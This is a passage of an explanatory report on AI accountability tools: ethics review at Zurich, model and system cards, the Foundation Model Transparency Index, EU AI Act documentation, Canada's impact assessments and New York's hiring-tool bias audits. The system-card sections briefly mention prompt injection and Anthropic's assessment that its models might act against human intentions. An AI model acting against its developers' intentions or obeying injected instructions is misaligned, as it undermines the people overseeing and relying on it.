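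Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich, was concerned about the profiling of users in the experiment. She told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university had conducted the research or individual researchers had acted on their own initiative, so she first had to work out whom to investigate.

The university promised a stricter review process and said the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. Some of this now appears in the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the form researchers use to decide whether they need a review. Researchers must now consider whether a study fits the norms of the platform or community where it takes place, though they may depart from local rules if they weigh and justify the ethical consequences. The Ethikkommission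 der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), apparently an earlier version, had no question about these norms.

The form has become weaker on another point. In 2022, a researcher who answered yes to any question about risk had to apply to the committee, but the 2026 version only recommends applying. Either change may have come before the Reddit case. The committee also refuses to register a study once data collection has begun, under the University of Zurich's guidance for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025).

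### What each reviewer could withhold

| Reviewer | What it could withhold | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's panel | A recommendation to release the grant | After the merit review, before the money arrived |
| NeurIPS's reviewers | Acceptance at the conference | After most of the research was complete |
| Zurich's committee | A positive opinion | Before the experiment |

Zurich's committee gave its advice early enough to prevent the harm, but the researchers could proceed without its approval. Approval matters more when a funder, a journal or the law requires it. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) specifies that a study's registration takes effect only once the researchers have met any conditions, so in those cases researchers who ignored the committee could lose funding or a publication.

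NeurIPS can reject a paper that researchers badly want accepted, but by then they have collected the data and can submit the paper elsewhere. Stanford's panel comes closest to combining good timing with leverage, but the institute makes the final decision, and a team with other funding can avoid the review altogether. Review at the grant stage can also come too late. One researcher whom Bernstein and colleagues interviewed could not act on the panel's concerns about data collection because the data had already been collected.

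## Model cards and system cards

Most AI products reach customers without review by a panel like Stanford's or a committee like Zurich's. The best evidence of how a developer built and tested a model is usually a document the developer wrote. Such a document cannot stop a release, but it can establish what the developer knew on a certain date and what it warned customers against. This matters if the developer and its customers later disagree about who should have prevented a harm.

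### Datasheets and model cards

A capacitor comes with a datasheet that lists its test results and the conditions in which it works. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed similar documents for machine learning datasets. A dataset's creators would answer seven groups of questions: why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped the work would make the creators think.

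One question on a datasheet is whether the dataset identifies groups of people, for example by age, and how large each group is. If the data supplier in the payroll clerk's case had answered it, the model developer would have known before training how few of the past hires were over fifty. But the developer would have had to trust the supplier's answer, since Gebru and colleagues did not intend a datasheet to serve as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

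Gebru also worked on model cards, with eight other researchers, most of them at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. Developers would report test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. The paper's sample card for a smile detector showed that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

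Their card has nine fields. The right-hand column shows what the developer of the clerk's scoring model might have written.

| Field | What the developer records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, whom to contact | Scoring model 2.3, March 2026 |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and out-of-scope uses | Helps recruiters decide which applications to read first. Out of scope: rejecting people whose applications nobody has read; any use before the employer has compared scores by age |
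| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Age and sex are relevant; tested by sex only |
| Metrics | Which errors the developer measured, and at what threshold | Share of suitable applicants scoring below 60 |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on, and why | 8,000 past applications to one employer |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can give them | Bought from a supplier; confidential |
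| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | 10% of suitable men and 11% of suitable women scored below 60 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | May repeat past employers' preferences |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, advice to users | Few applicants over 50 in the test data |

The two short phrases under "intended use" move most of the blame from the developer to its customers. Without them, the employer could argue that it had trusted an expert's product, but now it has ignored two written warnings. The vendor looks worse too, because it set a default cut-off that made it easy to reject people without reading their applications.

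It is fair to make the employer responsible for ensuring that a recruiter reads the applications, because only the employer can do that. The demand that the employer compare scores by age is harder to defend. The developer did not run this test and has left it to the customer, but a single employer may have too few older applicants to notice a difference. The developer has the skills to run the test and could buy or borrow the data. But a stated purpose also binds the developer. If the model fails at deciding which applications to read first, the developer cannot claim that the customer misused it.

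Mitchell and colleagues based out-of-scope uses on the warning labels on food and toys, and their examples were technical, such as a model that works only on black-and-white images. *Building Trust* (2024) goes further by proposing a separate "scope" field for known problems that the producer cannot or does not intend to fix. Its example is a language model with no protections, for which the producer rules out complaints about prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Buyers would benefit from knowing this, but a producer could also dismiss a report of a real hazard by pointing to the card.

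### What developers leave blank

Developers adopted model cards widely but filled them in selectively. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, in October 2022. They found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models, about 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card had.

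| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model but not how well it worked or where it failed. Those who did report test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which model cards were meant to prevent. Only 8.1% of the sections on use discussed misuse or out-of-scope uses. Model-building software automatically wrote about 85% of the environmental sections.

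Among the popular models' cards that had a limitations section, 89.2% included a disclaimer, compared with 11.6% across the whole site. A typical disclaimer, for a medical model, was that it "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". This warning is sensible, though it protects the developer at least as much as the patient.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users, which would give developers a selfish reason to write one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. The team added the cards in two batches a week apart and compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

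Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 47%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as in their comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the later batch also included Thanksgiving. It remains unclear whether fuller cards raise downloads, and the researchers did not examine whether anyone used the models more carefully.

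Documentation may have improved since. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. The apparent rise in evaluation reporting from 15% may partly result from the small sample and different method.

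### From the model to the system

A chatbot's developer adds instructions, filters and monitoring to the model, and these can change what the product does. Anthropic, for instance, offers one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A card for the model alone would not describe the difference between them.

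System cards cover the whole product. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and a longer one for the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card included findings from outside experts who had tried to make the model produce harmful output. Other leading laboratories now publish similar reports with their major models.

They have grown enormously. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, puts Anthropic's June 2026 system card at 319 pages. The September card ran to more than 200, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads these documents closely, went through the November card section by section in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. After a summary of the training, it covers:

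- tests under Anthropic's own safety policy, including whether the model could help someone make biological weapons and how well it works autonomously
- an update on the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions
- cybersecurity skills
- safeguards against harmful requests
- the safety of the model as an agent, including its use in influence campaigns and its resistance to prompt injection
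- the welfare of the model itself

Anthropic writes the cards but includes some outside work. The November card has a report by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, on the model's capabilities. METR's test findings for the 1 September card were consistent with one of Anthropic's own risk assessments.

The cards are much less informative about how Anthropic made the models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count (a measure of size), architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Hugging Face cards were almost the reverse, describing the training but omitting the limitations. Anthropic competes with other laboratories on its training methods, whereas a hobbyist who shares a model has little to lose by describing how it was trained.

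### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023 Google and six other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models they released to the public. The reports were to include the safety tests the companies had run and the models' limitations. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without such a report, and within days anyone could use it for free.

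Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, said that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, while it was still calling the model a preview.

Critics then complained about how little it contained. It lacked detailed results from tests for dangerous capabilities, and Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said outsiders could not verify whether Google was keeping its promises. Google's practice was to leave some of those results out of model cards and report them separately. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking other commitments it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied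 that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

The White House text set no deadline, which left room for Google's defence. A company can reasonably try out an unfinished model on a few volunteers before writing a full report. The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can use, because labelling it experimental does not make users safer. Still, the promise gave critics a definite commitment to hold Google to, which a general statement about valuing transparency would not have done.

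### Scoring the developers

Google also answered questions about Gemini 2.5 for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large model on which people build many products. The Index has stricter timing requirements than the White House text. A company earns the point for evaluating risks only if it tests the model before release and publishes the results at release.

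*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing. Thirty cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

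The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it put into answering.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, although a model trained on the questions can score well without being more capable. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, received no points for basic information about their models.

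IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies choose how open to be, and IBM's score shows that full disclosure is possible. But it may be harder for some companies than for others. The researchers point to copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason not to disclose their training data, and to the large sums that companies invest in computing.

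The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so companies appear to have lost almost everything they had gained, though changes in the indicators and in the mix of companies weaken the comparison. The researchers kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged, added 55 and made several others harder. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing a model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

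Some of the decline is probably real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used to train its 2024 model but not its 2025 model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

Even published information can be hard to find. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant material that they had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on 4 to 16. A customer with only an afternoon to search would probably find less than either.

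### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Article 53 requires providers to prepare three documents for different readers, as well as a policy for complying with copyright law.

| Document | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Architecture, size, training process, data, computing and energy use; also safety evaluations for models that pose "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
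| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | What the model can do, how to integrate it, its licence, the type and origin of its data | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems |
| Summary of training content | Main data sources and how the provider processed the data | Everyone |

The Model Documentation Form combines the first two documents. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025, and it indicates who is entitled to see each item. Providers of open-source models need not prepare these documents unless their model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary.

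If the clerk's vendor had built its tool on a general-purpose model, the vendor would be entitled to the Annex XII information. The employer would not be, because it only uses the finished tool. The clerk could read only the summary. Separately, hiring tools need their own technical file because they are high-risk systems.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider for violations, including supplying misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

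Compliance was poor before those powers took effect. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for public summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the EU published its template. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were trying to understand the requirements.

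The researchers found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss public project Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model but had not labelled as the required summary. They graded all five on 242 points, covering completeness, clarity and whether readers could act on the information.

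Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on data from users was missing.

A developer can get a high grade while telling the public little. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details. Blankvoort and colleagues also could not check whether the answers were true, because they had no access to the training data.

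Public releases of the models themselves do not fill this gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that any standard would soon prevent misleading cards. The developer chooses the tests, decides which results to publish and describes its own failures. The usual defence is that exaggerating in print is risky, because researchers, rivals and courts can hold the company to its claims.

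Their second sample card supports this defence. It covers a tool, built by Google's sister company Jigsaw, that scores online comments for toxicity. Some users had noticed that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card shows that version's results beside those of the fifth, which did much better, so readers can see the original problem and how much it improved.

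Regular publication can also show when a developer has changed its assessment. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions as "low rather than very low". It said recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. Publication also gives critics specific claims to dispute. Two days after the November card came out, Mowshowitz published a critique accusing Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about one of the autonomy risks.

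Outsiders can check some claims much more easily than others. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and repeat a test if the developer has published the questions and method. The developer of a closed model also controls who can use it. No company in the 2025 Index published enough information for others to reproduce its tests of the model's safeguards.

Anthropic's corrections to its system cards show the same limit. In April, a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator. Eleos could compare the card with its own report, but readers without the original transcripts could not tell which model had produced the quotation. Anthropic's June *System Card*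 (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also needed corrections within two days, including to figures labelled with the wrong model's name.

A further weakness of the defence is that developers can respond to the risk by publishing less. A company that lists its data sources gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, and one that reports a failed test invites bad publicity. A rival that discloses neither avoids both problems. If documentation is voluntary, holding developers to what they publish may therefore penalise the most candid developers most.

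A compulsory form reduces that advantage, because readers can see which fields are empty. Microsoft disclosed very little about Phi-4's training data, but Blankvoort and colleagues could compare its document with the EU's template and list what was missing. Only the authorities can do this with the technical documentation, because the public never sees it.

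## Canada's impact assessment for government algorithms

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess an automated system before they use it to make decisions about the public, and to publish the result. The directive took effect in April 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. Departments complete the assessment, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, by answering an online questionnaire. Their answers produce a score, and the higher the score, the more safeguards the department must add.

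The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" that a department uses to make an administrative decision or related assessment about a client. (The Secretariat writes management rules for the whole federal government.) The software doesn't have to use machine learning, and it is covered even if it only assists a human official. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives public service hiring as an example, so if the payroll clerk had applied for a federal job, the department would have had to assess the screening tool.

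### Who answers for it

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant rather than a politician, is responsible for completing the assessment, publishing it and applying the safeguards it requires, unless the head of the department names someone else. The form has a field for the assistant deputy minister's name.

A department keeps this duty when it buys the system from a vendor. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a department that licenses software must keep the right to test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outside auditors examine it.

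Staff fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they publish the second version as the final result. Readers may therefore never see which answers changed. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, can choose any penalty that Canada's financial administration law allows.

### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk.

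| Risk area | Examples of what it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it changes with use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, whether the decision is reversible | 20 | 52 |
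| Data | Personal information, security, steps to reduce bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions produce a mitigation score of up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as audit trails, privacy protection and a way to appeal. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw score; otherwise, the raw score doesn't change.

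The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels: Level I (up to 25%, little or no impact), Level II (26–50%, moderate), Level III (51–75%, high) or Level IV (76–100%, very high).

A system's use of data can add slightly more to its score than its effects on people's lives. This is partly reasonable, because personal information creates its own risks. But a tool that makes a serious decision using very little data could score lower than one that makes a less serious decision using many databases.

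### A benefits-screening tool with a raw score of 58%

Suppose a department wants software to screen applications for a disability benefit. The department's answers add up to 98 of a possible 169 risk points, or 58%.

In its first assessment, the department has consulted few people and has no proper appeal process. It earns 40 of 77 mitigation points, or 52%, so it gets no deduction. The score stays at 58%, which is Level III.

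The department then improves its plans and earns 65 points, or 84%. It can now deduct 15% of the raw score: 58% × 0.85 = 49.3%, which is Level II. (The wording could also mean 15 percentage points, which would give 43%, still Level II.)

The table shows what each result would require under the 2023 text of the directive.

| Safeguard | Weak mitigation: Level III | Strong mitigation: Level II |
|---|---|---|
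| Peer review | At least one qualified expert reviews the system, and the department publishes the review or a summary | The same |
| Notice | A plain-language notice wherever people apply, plus published documentation about the system | The notice only |
| Human involvement | People intervene at specified points and make the final decision | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
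| Approval to operate | Head of the department | No special approval |

At either level, a department can instead meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Level IV, peer review requires at least two experts, and the Treasury Board must approve the system.

The deduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early, when they are cheapest to add, but it takes effect too suddenly. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department with 61 mitigation points must have a human make every final decision. A department with 62 need not, even though an applicant whom its software wrongly rejects loses the same benefit.

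The deduction lowers a system's level only when its raw score is not far above a boundary. A system at 58% drops from Level III to Level II, but one at 60% drops only to 51% and stays at Level III. Departments whose scores are near a boundary therefore have the most to gain from answering generously.

### Few assessments for many systems

Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University, spent two years compiling a list of government algorithms from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. By April 2024 she had found 303 automated tools, 95% of them used by federal agencies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. By then, the government had published 18 impact assessments.

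A Treasury Board spokesperson said that the directive covers systems that directly affect individuals or businesses, which many of the tools did not. This is a fair reply for some of them, such as the machine learning that the Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses to track invasive plants and insects. Redden's list also included pilot projects, and it was often unclear whether a tool was still in use. So 18 out of 303 is not a compliance rate, but the gap is large enough to need a fuller explanation.

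According to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helped oversee the process, told Kaye that their quality had improved over five years but was still uneven. In the early years, IT departments often completed the assessments, and Deshaies thought technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to do so. Departments can ask his team for help but do not have to.

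*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment form begins with yes-or-no questions that leave no room to elaborate. One is "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", which two careful officials could answer differently.

Another difficulty was the timing of publication, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* covers. An assessment published after launch can still help someone challenge a decision, but it comes too late for anyone to object to the design. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in April 2023 required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review's findings before launch. According to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, internal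 reviewers also warned in an unpublished report that the directive was too narrow and could damage public trust.

### The 2025 revision and the federal AI register

The government revised the directive again on 24 June 2025. The changes were meant to make senior officials more accountable and to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The questionnaire became more detailed and gave departments more space to explain a system's effects, which partly addresses the complaint about yes-or-no questions. It now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in late 2024.

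During the review, officials had proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication and sign a report to the Secretariat confirming that the department had complied. The signature matters because an official who has signed a false statement cannot easily blame the IT department for it. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of those reports. The current guidance does tell departments to "review, approve and update" their published assessments.

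In November 2025 the government also launched its first register of AI systems across the federal government. The register lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 39% of the systems were in production and 44% in development. About 86% were for government employees to use, and 21.4% used personal information.

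That last figure suggests roughly 88 systems handle information about people. It is only a rough guide to how many assessments there should be, since some of the 88 are unfinished and others may not be used in decisions. But Das and colleagues also found few completed assessments among the register's entries.

They argue that the register makes AI look like reliable office equipment and leaves out the human judgement needed to use it. One entry covers a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 databases of personal information, more than any other system listed. The entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller stopped because of a flag could not tell from the register whether the officers had to act on it.

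Other systems may be missing altogether. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. It may appear under another name, but an applicant who knows only the name used in the news would probably not find it.

Some of these gaps come from how officials built the register. They assembled it from existing records, including impact assessments, parliamentary answers and access-to-information requests, and called it an early version for gathering feedback. Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, recommended linking to the available assessments. In June 2026 officials were drafting a second version, due by the end of the year, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The government has committed to a register that covers how each model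 was trained and what its owners do about bias.

### Registers in Britain and New York

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to publish what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it and who is responsible for it. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, it produces no score and triggers no safeguards. In Britain, as in Canada, outsiders made their own list of government algorithms. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, launched a database of 41 in February 2023 and had found 55 by October, including tools that affected policing, benefits and immigration (*The Tracking Automated Government register*, 2023).

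New York City keeps an inventory of the algorithms its agencies use. This is separate from the city's bias audits of hiring software, which apply to private employers. A 2026 state audit faulted the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. An agency may leave out a tool because its staff would rather not discuss it or don't think of an old scoring formula as an algorithm.

Redden and the Public Law Project avoided that problem by searching for tools themselves, but they had no right to see the agencies' internal records. Redden's sources often did not reveal what data a tool used or whether it had caused problems. A register would be more reliable if officials had to report their systems and someone independent searched for the ones they had missed.

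### Departments that score themselves

A department that completes an assessment usually wants to use the system. It also rates how serious the system's effects are, and that rating helps determine whether anyone else reviews the system. The directive requires no peer review at Level I, so a department that scores a risky system too low can avoid the review most likely to expose the mistake. Zurich's checklist for researchers has the same weakness.

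The instructions make this worse by requiring staff who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions, a department that has not found out whether its system poses a certain risk gets the same score as one that has checked and found no risk. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be safer and would also give staff a reason to investigate them.

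An outside auditor can catch what a department overlooks or prefers not to examine. In the province of Ontario, which has its own AI directive, the Office of the Auditor General reviewed a service that uses face recognition to confirm people's identity online. Its report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), found that the ministry had not addressed gaps in the vendor's test reports.

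Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the department knows its system best. Publishing a false answer is also risky, as it is with model cards, and here a named official is responsible for the answer. Departments must be ready to provide evidence for their answers on request.

Immigration lawyers have made some use of the published assessments. The immigration department published one for a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme, and with it an analysis of the tool's effects by gender and age. Lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. William Tao and other lawyers learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Tao called the disclosure "unheard of". It gave lawyers something specific to question, but Kaye does not report that the department corrected the tool or reopened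 any decision because of it.

People without a lawyer are less likely to benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance tool is 20 pages long. The tool identifies old claims that staff probably do not need to recalculate because the result would stay the same. The department scored it at Level I, with 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. As a safeguard, officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But Level I does not require the department to notify clients, so a claimant whose payment was wrong might never know she had a reason to ask.

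## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Canadian departments assess their own systems, but New York City requires private employers to use an independent auditor. The City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people with automated software unless such an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

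### What an employer has to do

The law applies to hiring and promotion for jobs based at a New York office, including remote jobs attached to one. It covers early screening as well as the final decision. An employer that wants to use a tool must:

- have an independent auditor calculate, every year, how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities
- publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date it began using the tool
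- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

In its comments on the draft rules, the hospital group NYU Langone objected to the ten-day wait between notifying candidates and using a tool (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2022). It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year, about 29 for each, and did not want to delay urgent hiring. The final rules mostly remove the delay because an employer can post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for any later vacancy. However, candidates may apply without seeing the notice. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the employer does not have to provide one.

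The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so an employer that used one daily for a year could owe as much as $546,500. Each failure to give a required notice is also a separate violation.

New York City's law bans using an unaudited hiring tool but not selling one, so its duties fall on the employer rather than the vendor. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit". This is partly reasonable because the employer picks the cut-off score and decides how much the score matters. But most employers did not build the tool and cannot inspect it. A vendor may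 commission an audit and share it with customers, who remain responsible for having one. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a shared audit only if it gave the auditor its own data.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city does not approve auditors, and the company can choose and pay its own. This arrangement raises doubts about the audits, as it does about certification.

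### The selection rate and the impact ratio

The calculation is set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
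|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75, which is below 0.80 (four-fifths), the usual US benchmark for possible discrimination. If the tool had selected four more women, their rate would have been 32% and their ratio exactly 0.80.

The benchmark is crude, as Fred Oswald of Rice University explained in his comments on the draft rules. A tool that selects 1.5% of one group and 2% of another fails with a gap of half a percentage point, while one that selects 76% and 95% passes with a gap of 19 points. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. The tool in the table rejects 70% of women and 60% of men, so women are 1.17 times as likely to be rejected. That is within the equivalent limit for rejections, which is five-fourths, or 1.25.

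Local Law 144 sets no consequence for any ratio, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, including a local one that the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces, but the audit does not trigger an investigation.

Some tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score and compares the share of each group above it. The city's own sample audit covers a tool that scores "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, against 75% of Hispanic men, so Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33. The sample doesn't comment on this ratio, because the ratio doesn't affect compliance with the law. A ratio can also rest on very little data. The sample includes only twelve Asian women, and two more scores above the median among them would have raised their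 ratio to 0.56.

The share of each group scoring above the median may be the wrong measure. If a recruiter reads only the top tenth of applications, two groups could have equal shares above the median but very unequal chances of having their applications read.

Averages across jobs can hide bias too. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity audited hiring tools, warned the city about software that is fair for nurses but unfair for engineers. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men for nursing jobs, and 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men for engineering jobs. Overall it selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group, a ratio of 1.00, but the women's ratio in engineering is 0.50. The city lets auditors combine data from different kinds of jobs. O'Sullivan also pointed out that a useless tool can look fair because it rejects everyone equally.

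The most serious omission for the payroll clerk is age. The audits only have to cover sex, race and ethnicity, so her employer could publish excellent ratios for a tool that rejects almost everyone over fifty.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

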